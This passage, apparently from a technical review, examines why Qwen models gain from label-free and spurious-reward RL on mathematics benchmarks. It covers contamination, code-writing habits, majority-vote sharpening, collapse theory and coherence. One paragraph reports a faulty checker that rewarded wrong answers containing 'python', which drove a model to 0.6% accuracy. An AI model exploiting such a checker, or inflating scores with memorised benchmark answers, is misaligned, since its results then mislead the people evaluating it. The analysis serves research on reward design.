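On MATH-500, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because pass@k counts a memorised answer as a success. A model that has seen the answers will have a high pass@k, so Wu, Wang and colleagues will class it as strong at the task. Qwen in mathematics is the case they mark as both strong and possibly contaminated. Their measure predicts when label-free RL will raise a benchmark score, but on a leaked benchmark it doesn't show whether the model will do better on problems it hasn't seen.

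The two explanations are harder to separate when comparing model sizes, because larger models tend both to solve more problems and, as the Qwen3 results show, to remember more of the benchmark. An upward trend with size on MATH-500 would therefore fit either explanation. Comparing sizes on problems written after the models' release would help, provided the problems are easy enough for the models to solve some. LiveMathBench is barely suitable for this at 7B, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7% of it before training.

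## A third explanation: reasoning habits learned from pretraining text

The third explanation of Qwen's lead is that its pretraining gave it useful reasoning habits that Llama and OLMo lack. Pretraining text teaches a model ways of working, such as writing a short program or checking an intermediate result. The model may use a good method only some of the time, so it can fail a problem it knows how to solve because of the way it writes out the solution. Almost any training makes the model's common habits more frequent, which raises the score if those habits are good. This would explain why Qwen gains even from worthless rewards.

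### Five rewards on ten models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families with GRPO on mathematics problems, changing only the reward. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The last column shows each gain divided by the gain from correct labels.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain (points) | Share |
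|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | an answer that matches the answer key | 29.1 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote | an answer that matches the most frequent of 64 earlier samples | 27.1 | 0.93 |
| Incorrect labels | an answer that matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 0.83 |
| Random | any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 | 0.74 |
| Format | any answer with a final result in a box | 13.8 | 0.47 |

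Unlike in TTRL, this majority vote took place once, before training. Its share of 0.93 is less impressive given that the random reward reached 0.74 without any information about the answers. The random reward also worked when Shao and colleagues changed its probability to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. Only a probability of zero, which gives the model nothing to learn from, left the score unchanged.

The two general Qwen2.5 models, at 1.5B and 7B, improved clearly with all four other rewards, including the incorrect labels. Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards almost never helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. The OLMo 2 7B base model and its fine-tuned version changed little with spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct labels. The base and instruct versions of Llama at 3B and 8B gained much less than the Qwen models. Models from the same family tended to behave alike,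 which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data.

Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on all ten models, using the original code and settings. It worked well on the Qwen models but often brought no gain on the others. Zuo and colleagues, in contrast, report gains of 15 to 18 points on MATH-500 for two Llama instruct models. Shao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each new model, so some of the failures may reflect settings that suited Qwen better.

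Smaller models benefited less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed over 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that random rewards can bring out, but this could include memorised answers as well as reasoning habits.

### Writing Python without running it

The habit Shao and colleagues studied most closely is "code reasoning". Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution and then writes the output it predicts, although it cannot run the program. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a program using the distance formula, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly concluded that the distance is $3\sqrt{13}$.

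Before training, the ten models differed greatly in how often they used code on MATH-500 and in how well it worked. Shao and colleagues counted any answer containing the word "python" as code. Figures are in per cent.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
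| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B, the OLMo 2 base model and the Llama instruct models never wrote code. The paper reports Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the model's starting score of 49.4%. The fine-tuned OLMo model's figure of 40.0% is based on about ten answers.

Within the Qwen family, the habit of writing code helps the two mathematics models, but the general 7B model, which writes code almost all the time, does worse with it.

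Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data contained many solutions with code. They found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, but stopped using code when they retold the questions as a different story. If the habit of using code depends on the familiar wording of benchmark questions, it may be hard to separate from contamination.

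Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more often during training with every reward. For most rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With the random reward it rose more slowly, reaching 95.6%. With correct labels it later declined, as the model became better at solving problems in words. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, wrote less code when trained with correct labels, the majority vote or incorrect labels, and questions on which it switched from code to words accounted for 93.9% of its average gain.

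This fits the idea that training leads a model to use its better method more often, but a random reward doesn't favour the better method. If it only reinforces the most common method, it should make Qwen2.5-7B use code, its worse method, even more often. Yet Wu, Wang and colleagues found that random rewards raised this model's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points, which the habit of writing code can't easily explain.

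### How much of the gain comes from code

Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to each MATH-500 question before training and after 150 steps. Their percentages give the following net increases in questions solved, out of 500.

| Reward | Total | Words, then code | Words both times | Code, then words | Code both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 144 | 36 | 62 | 32 | 14 |
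| Majority vote | 135 | 68 | 29 | 14 | 24 |
| Incorrect labels | 121 | 71 | 18 | 4 | 28 |
| Format | 110 | 83 | 8 | −2 | 21 |
| Random | 78 | 64 | 16 | 7 | −9 |

Switching from words to code accounts for 82% of the gain from random rewards, half the gain from the majority vote and a quarter of the gain from correct labels. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post about the paper, argues that much of the benefit of RL for these models comes from making them use code more. These figures support this for random rewards but not for correct labels. Even on this model, training on the majority vote does more than increase the use of code, since the switch accounts for only half the gain.

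The random run also improved on the 33 questions that the model answered in words both before and after training, from 15 correct to 31. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so many of the original answers in words must have failed for a reason that training easily removes. Repetition may be one such reason, since Shao and colleagues identify writing without repetition as another useful behavior that RL easily brings out. They present code as a case study, not a complete explanation.

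They then tried to change the amount of code directly, most simply by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change (points) | Usual prompt | Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | −2.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
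| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is evidence against the explanation that the model simply uses code on easier questions. If the opening didn't change accuracy on the questions that the model already answered with code, it must have raised accuracy on the others from 28% to about 71%, so those questions were evidently not too hard for the model.

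But the Python opening changes more than how often a model uses code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers, with 39.9% accuracy, so using it every time should have made little difference, but its score fell to 22.2%. A control with a different prompt also raises doubt about whether more code explains the gains. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, more than the Python opening did. The model's usual prompt may lower its score in a way that many different changes can fix.

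Shao and colleagues also rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in over 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they did from the Python opening, while other models improved little. Such a reward can greatly reduce accuracy when the word isn't associated with correct answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also accepted wrong answers containing "python". The model trained with this checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

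Suppressing code gave mixed results. Shao and colleagues changed several rewards so that an answer earned one only if it also avoided the word "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain from the format reward disappeared. With incorrect labels, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, but the gains on AMC and AIME shrank. Code therefore seems necessary for the gain from the format reward but not for the gain from incorrect labels.

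The ban helped models that were bad at code. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 model got worse with the format reward or incorrect labels alone, but when the ban was added, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with incorrect labels. This is good evidence that habits matter outside Qwen, and that a reward containing no correct answers can help another family if it discourages a harmful habit. However, someone first has to know which habit to discourage, and Shao and colleagues learned this from labelled results.

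The AIME results are harder to explain this way, because a useful habit of writing solutions should help on new questions about as much as on old ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards, 10.2 from incorrect labels and 10.3 from the format reward, compared with 15.3 from correct labels. On AIME 2025, held after the model's training data cutoff, rewards other than correct labels changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so the scores are noisy, but memorised answers explain the drop in gains more easily than a habit does.

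A further result suggests that what a model tends to write is only part of the explanation. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, and got different results. The difference must therefore come from how each checkpoint reacted to the training.

In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues emphasize GRPO's clipping rule more. They believe it amplifies a model's existing tendencies, though researchers disagree about its role. They also write that Qwen's large gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

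### Checking and backtracking in Countdown

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of useful habits on the game of Countdown, in which a player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30-25+3)\times 4$. The researchers generated the numbers and targets at random, so memorised answers are unlikely to matter.

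The base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B were trained for 250 steps with PPO, an older RL algorithm that GRPO derives from. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. By the end, it reached about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high"
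- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any RL, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four reasoning habits more often than Llama 3.2 3B did, and also more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twenty times its size. Family therefore mattered more than size on this measure. The larger Llama model generally used the habits more than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked.

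To test whether the behaviors cause the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before RL on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to use particular behaviors. After this "priming", RL improved Llama at least as much as it improved Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviors, RL increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

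The controls make this much stronger evidence than a correlation. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone don't help. Priming with solutions that showed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. Llama therefore only needed to learn from Claude how to search for solutions, not the correct solutions themselves. But all five sets of examples included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the other behaviors would have been enough without it.

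Priming on Countdown might teach habits that work only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on more general mathematical text. They examined 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then selected documents that contained the four behaviors and a control set with few of them, and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. After RL, the Llama model trained on the first set matched Qwen, while the one trained on the control set improved little.

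That is a tiny amount of text compared with the trillion tokens that went into Qwen2.5-Math, so a lack of useful habits may take little training to fix. But Gandhi and colleagues told the rewriting model to include the target behaviors in the first set and gave no such instruction for the control set, so some of what Llama learned may have come from a larger Qwen model rather than the web text. A later method, *SkillFactory*, avoids using a stronger teacher by rearranging the model's own samples into training examples before RL.

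### From correct rewards to label-free RL

Gandhi and colleagues rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for correct format, so any conclusion about label-free RL is an inference from their results. They argue that RL can strengthen only behaviors that appear in successful answers. If checking and backtracking make correct answers more common, the majority vote should be right more often, and rewarding agreement with it should strengthen the same habits. If most samples agree on a mistake, that reward will strengthen whatever habits led to the mistake.

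Llama fell behind Qwen on Countdown even when trained with correct rewards. Its lack of useful habits can therefore explain why it gains fewer points than Qwen, but the Countdown result doesn't show that Llama recovers a smaller share of the supervised gain. Gandhi and colleagues didn't run the experiment that would test this, which is to train a primed and an unprimed Llama model, each once with correct labels and once with majority votes.

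In He and colleagues' stability runs, the distilled Qwen model's majority-vote rewards stayed accurate throughout training. Habits it learned from DeepSeek's R1, such as checking its work, may have helped, but R1's solutions could also have improved the model's mathematics in other ways.

### Tasks other than mathematics

Code use doesn't explain the results on logic puzzles. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often on these puzzles, as they do in mathematics, whereas random and format rewards didn't significantly change how often it used code. Yet random rewards raised its accuracy on some logic benchmarks and lowered it on BBH. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct almost never used code on the Operation tasks, before or after training with spurious rewards, but its accuracy on them also improved.

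Other habits could still be responsible for those gains. But researchers can usually find some behavior that became more frequent as accuracy rose, so the explanation risks fitting any result. It is predictive only if researchers count the behavior before training, as Gandhi and colleagues did, and then show that adding or removing it changes the gain. Their evidence comes from one arithmetic game, where backtracking and verification mattered most. They expect the principle to extend to other fields, but do not identify which behaviors would matter in programming, games or creative writing.

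The explanation does fit the finding that Qwen has no obvious advantage with ICM. The base model writes out no reasoning in ICM, so habits like writing code and backtracking have little chance to help.

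## A fourth explanation: confidence that agrees with correctness

Memorised answers, skill and good reasoning habits could all help label-free RL in the same way, by making a model's most frequent answer the right one. The fourth explanation is that this agreement between frequency and correctness matters, regardless of its source. On this view, label-free RL only makes a model's most frequent answers more frequent, so it improves the model if those answers are usually right and harms it if they are usually wrong.

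This differs from the skill explanation because pass@k can be high even on questions where the model's favourite answer is wrong.

### How a vote sharpens one answer

He and colleagues start from a standard RL objective, which adds up the expected reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

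The policy $\pi^*$ that maximises this has a known form, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. Every solution that ends in the majority answer therefore has its probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, every other solution keeps its old weight, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$ before the step, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

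$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each idealised step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. With $\beta=1$ the factor is about 2.72, so a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

Real updates cover only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the ideal step. Near the end, the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. They checked this on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one alone with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer stayed the same on all four. On one problem, its share of the samples rose from 6.6% to 99.0% after 50 steps.

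The derivation also assumes that each step starts from the current model. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the ideal solution for a stable vote would apply the multiplication only once, and the share in the example would stop at 0.64. In practice, such a penalty has a weak effect. When He and colleagues added one, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, and collapse came only about 40 steps later.

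The argument is less complete for confidence rewards. He et al. sketch a proof for rewards that rise with the probability of the answer, but they say that self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, needs a separate analysis. In their abstract, they claim that all such methods converge towards sharpening, which is more than they prove.

### Two models on ten problems

An invented example shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to what sharpening will do. Model A gives the right answer in 52% of its samples on seven of ten problems. On the other three, it gives the right answer in 12% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%, so its average accuracy is 40%. Model B gives the right answer in 45% of its samples on two of the ten problems, where that is its most common answer. On the other eight, it gives the right answer in 20% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%, so its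 average accuracy is 25%. The table gives their average accuracy, in per cent, over idealised steps with $\beta=1$.

| Model | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 54 | 63 | 67 | 70 |
| B | 25 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

Each model's accuracy ends at the share of problems on which its initial majority answer was right, which is the untrained model's score under majority voting. Ideal training with correct labels would take both models to 100%, since each produces the right answer to every problem at least some of the time. The label-free gain is therefore 0.50 of the supervised gain for A and −0.07 for B. A small difference between two base models could determine whether label-free training helps at all, if it changes the most common answer on many problems.

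### What happens in training

The most direct test used 25 problems from MATH-500. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately for 100 epochs, then checked the model's answer when it always picks the most probable next token. On 22 problems, training did not change whether this answer was right and only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The reward was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, not a vote, so these runs support the sharpening view in general more than the theorem about voting.

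Training on many problems at once gave more mixed results. On about 17,000 mathematics problems, the majority-vote reward at first matched or beat correct labels on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, but then the model collapsed. He and colleagues tuned four settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found for the majority vote, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

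The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The vote and self-certainty rewards declined more slowly. Across different numbers of samples per question, self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved the model much, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that every such method eventually fails.

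Sharpening each problem separately can explain why gains stop, but it can't explain why accuracy fell to zero in one extreme test. A model that gave its most common answer to each problem would still score as well as its original vote. In the test, He and colleagues took one round of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates towards those fixed votes. The reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero.

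Wrong votes can't be the whole cause either. The vote becomes more reliable with more samples per question, yet training collapsed sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. He and colleagues think larger votes also strengthen the push towards the majority. Something that happens between problems must be part of the explanation.

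### Why the number of problems matters

He et al. trained the same 1.7B model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and those on 512 always did.

The result is surprising because a model sees each problem far more often when the set is small. In 600 steps, it trains on each of 32 problems 600 times, but on each of 512 problems only about 38 times. On the small set, the samples soon agreed almost completely, yet accuracy elsewhere did not fall. He et al. suggest that the model then makes small adjustments specific to those problems, whereas a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. In support, they found that the KL divergence between the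 trained and original models was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

This may explain why TTRL, which adapts a model to one small benchmark at a time, looks safer than large-scale training. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems, accuracy rose and stayed up on both AMC and AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues' MATH-500 runs used about as many problems as the smallest set on which training collapsed, but made only ten passes through them.

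Training on a small set can be safe even when the votes are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the untrained model's vote was wrong and the winning answer had over 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the answer key, but the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. It must have learned something more general than the right answers to the training problems, such as a better format or a habit of committing to one line of reasoning. The model was again a Qwen base model, and Shao and colleagues had already found that a Qwen model gains a lot from wrong labels. The same experiment on a Llama base model would show whether the result depends on the family.

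### Ding's theory of collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why collapse needs many problems. In the simplest case, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and $z_i$ is the log-odds that the model answers + on problem $i$. With votes of three samples, the average push on a problem is $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of +. The push is always towards the more likely answer, and it shrinks as the model becomes certain.

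The problems also share one parameter, which moves all the answers in the same direction. In a language model this could be a preference for some number or some format. Together the two effects give

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of problems, $\lambda$ the strength of the shared parameter and $\langle F\rangle$ the average push over all problems. Each problem supplies only $1/N$ of the training signal, so its own answer settles more slowly as $N$ grows. The shared parameter collects the signal from every problem and doesn't slow down.

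If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel. Random sampling upsets the balance slightly, and the imbalance then grows for as long as the problems are undecided, which here means that $p$ lies between about 21% and 79%. With few problems, each one settles on its own answer before the shared push becomes large. With many, the shared push wins and the model ends up giving the same answer to everything. The number of problems at which this happens is roughly

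$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^{\star}/F(a)\big]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the log-odds of each problem's preferred answer at the start, and $F^{\star}$ is the largest value that $F$ can take.

A less certain model has a smaller $F(a)$, so it takes fewer problems to make it collapse. Its answers take longer to settle, which gives the shared push more time to grow. The effect was very large in Ding's simulations with $\lambda=0.1$. The table gives the number of problems at which half of the runs collapsed.

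| Starting probability of the preferred answer | Problems needed for collapse |
|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| above 79% | no collapse at any size tested |

Ding's theory fits the finding that base models, whose output has higher entropy, collapsed sooner than models fine-tuned on worked solutions. It fits the results on size less well. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, so by the theory the larger model must have been either less certain or working on problems that were more strongly coupled for it. The theory allows for stronger coupling in the larger model but doesn't predict it.

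The simulations follow the same simplified equations as the theory, so they mainly confirm the mathematics. Ding also trained a small Transformer to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version with no parameter that could push all its answers the same way never collapsed, but did once Ding added such a parameter back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network.

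Predicting which networks would collapse was much harder. Forecasts from measurements on the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, although they ranked the cases well by risk. One network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced over all problems. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models, so it is still unknown whether the theory explains the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

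### Using collapse to rank base models

If label-free RL lasts longer on a base model whose preferences are mostly right, the time to collapse should indicate how good those preferences are. He et al. use this idea to define the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards match those from the answer key. They compare it with the gain from training on correct labels for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, measured on AIME 2024.

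Models that collapsed later also gained more from correct labels. The correlation is strong according to He and colleagues, though they state no coefficient, and they consider the timing of collapse a better predictor than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1. Measuring it also takes less compute than full training. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps and about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion tokens for training all seven models with labels.

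The evidence is weaker than a strong correlation suggests. In the fast runs, three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted until at least step 112. Two well-separated groups can produce a high correlation even if the measure can't rank the models within either group. If the groups mostly match model families, the measure may only be separating Qwen from the other families.

The measure is defined by comparing the vote's rewards with an answer key, so a developer without a key can't compute it as defined, although He and colleagues say it needs no correct answers.

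The result links the two quantities compared in the share of the supervised gain. A base model that withstands label-free training also tends to gain more from training with labels, so some of what looks like a special ability to learn without labels may be a general readiness for RL.

### Does confidence match correctness better in larger models?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives in 60% of its samples are right 60% of the time. Sharpening can't lower such a model's accuracy on average. Let $p_a$ be the share of samples that give answer $a$. A single sample is then right with probability $\sum_a p_a^2$, and the most common answer is right with probability $\max_a p_a$, which is at least as large. For example, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a single sample is right 46% of the time and the most common answer is right 60% of the time.

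A vote can be right even if the model is not calibrated, because only the most common answer has to be correct. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right more than twice as often as you would expect from the share of samples that gave the most common answer. A model this underconfident has a lot to gain from sharpening.

The difference between vote accuracy and single-sample accuracy is therefore more informative about label-free RL than strict calibration is. He et al. report vote accuracy at different numbers of samples for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. A two-sample vote with ties broken at random has, on average, the same accuracy as a single sample, so the first column serves as the starting accuracy in per cent.

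| Model | 2 samples | 32 samples | 1,024 samples | Gain from voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.1 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.2 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 17.6 |

Voting helped the larger model almost twice as much as the smaller one. The smaller model's vote became slightly less accurate beyond 32 samples. This happens when a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, because a small vote sometimes picks the right answer by chance, while a large vote reliably picks the most common one.

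The evidence comes from only two models, and the benchmark may be contaminated. It is labelled AIME 2024 but is probably AMC, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 42% of the AMC questions from memory. A memorised answer is both favoured by the model and correct, so the larger model's advantage may partly reflect leaked questions.

The evidence on training stage is indirect. In both the Qwen and Llama families, a version fine-tuned on worked solutions started with lower entropy than the base model, so it was more confident, and more of its vote rewards were correct. These figures don't show whether the fine-tuned models' confidence matched their accuracy.

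Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5 models, and He and colleagues attribute this partly to better-calibrated uncertainty. They infer the better calibration from the stability, so it isn't independent evidence that calibration causes stability.

He and colleagues tracked the correlation between confidence and correctness while training models with confidence rewards. For three of the four rewards, sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the samples more varied, kept this correlation higher and delayed collapse. The agreement that the fourth explanation relies on therefore depends on how researchers sample from the model and how long they have trained it, as well as on the base model itself.

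### Coherence across questions

A vote looks for the favourite answer to each question separately. ICM looks for a set of labels that fit together, and a related theory describes what that adds. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-probability under the pretrained model:

$$\chi=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}\big),$$

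where $a_n$ is the answer to question $n$. ICM's mutual predictability is almost the same sum, except that it predicts each answer from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues show that debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in turn, fits their framework exactly.

Their example is about which sauce someone has with burgers and with fries. Mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 30%, while mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries has 17.5%. When each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries, by 35% to 30% in both cases. The most coherent pair of answers therefore doesn't include the most likely answer to either question. In the same way, ICM could recover correct labels for questions on which the model's separate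 guesses are mostly wrong, if the correct labels form a pattern the model knows well.

The theory also explains why the base model should matter. A coherent set of answers takes few bits to describe, and the true answers take fewer bits the better the pretrained model approximates the process that produced them. Qiu and colleagues prove that when a few correct labels are also given, a pretrained model is in this sense the best available guide by a worst-case standard.

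The guarantee is loose, however. With 1,000 labelled examples and a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound guarantees only, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on all questions is within 32 points of accuracy on the labelled ones. Without labels, the bound gives no information about accuracy, and the link between coherence and truth rests on a conjecture. The theory is compatible with ICM's success on Llama, but it doesn't predict how large a model has to be before the truth is its most coherent set of answers.

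### How training can beat the vote

The main difficulty for the sharpening view is that TTRL-trained models score higher than it allows. If training only strengthened the untrained model's majority answer to each problem, the trained model could never score higher than the untrained model's majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC, that vote scores about 51% in He and colleagues' table, but the trained model's single answers averaged 68.1%. The gap is equivalent to about 14 of the 83 AMC questions changing from a wrong majority answer to a right one.

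The size of the excess is uncertain. For the 1.5B model on AMC, Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model's average beat the original 16-sample vote by over 20 points, while He and colleagues later found a gap of 11.6 points. The excess may be small on AIME 2024, where the trained 7B model scored 40.2% and the initial vote was right on 37% of the questions, a difference of about one question in 30. However, Zuo and colleagues describe the margin over a 64-sample vote as considerable on every benchmark they tested.

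They give two reasons for the excess. One is the "lucky hits" among wrong answers, but these can't lift a model above the ceiling by themselves. When the vote is wrong, the right answer gets no reward, so in the idealised update it becomes less likely relative to the winning answer, as do all the others. Lucky hits may limit the damage on such a question, but they don't make its right answer more likely.

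Their other reason is more promising. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so the labels improve if the model does. Zuo et al. found that the accuracy of the vote rose throughout training on AMC, along with the accuracy of single answers. Some majorities must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which violates the theorem's first condition. He et al. had checked that condition only by training on one problem at a time, so nothing learned on other problems could change the vote.

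Learning across problems would explain how a majority can change. Suppose that on some question a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples, gives a particular wrong answer in 35%, and runs out of space in the remaining 35%, so the vote is wrong. From easier questions, where its votes are right, the model learns to finish its answers within the available space. If two-thirds of the previously unfinished samples now reach the right answer, that answer's share rises to 53%, and the vote then rewards it.

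Several results support this account. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found that it also improved substantially on the others. He and colleagues trained their 1.7B model on single problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. They had chosen those two from problems whose answers label-free training could correct, so the result shows only that such transfer can happen.

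The improvement that transfers may not be mathematical, since learning to finish in time would raise scores on nearly any benchmark. The excess over the vote is therefore compatible with the view that training elicits habits the model already has. He et al. conclude that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems, but they compare the trained model only with the original model's votes. To show that it can solve problems the original model could not, they would have to compare it with the original model's pass@k.

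The parameters that problems share may thus cause both the gains beyond the vote and the collapse. Ding's model covers only the collapse. It includes a helpful kind of sharing, in which settling one problem helps to settle the others, but this increases confidence in the answer that is already most likely for each problem and can't replace a wrong answer with a right one.

A direct test would be to train a separate copy of the model on each AMC question and compare the copies' combined score with that of one model trained on all the questions. If the copies stop at about 51% and the single model reaches 68%, learning across problems accounts for the difference. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor He and colleagues report this test.

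## A fifth explanation: the training algorithm and the way gains are measured

The explanations so far attribute Qwen's lead to the model itself, but part of the lead may come from the experiments. GRPO may make a model's likely outputs even more likely when the rewards carry no information, and a poor prompt or scoring program can make an untrained model look weaker than it is. Either effect could give one family large gains and another small ones.

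### Clipping under random rewards

GRPO samples a batch of answers and can then make several updates from it. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability at the time of sampling:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

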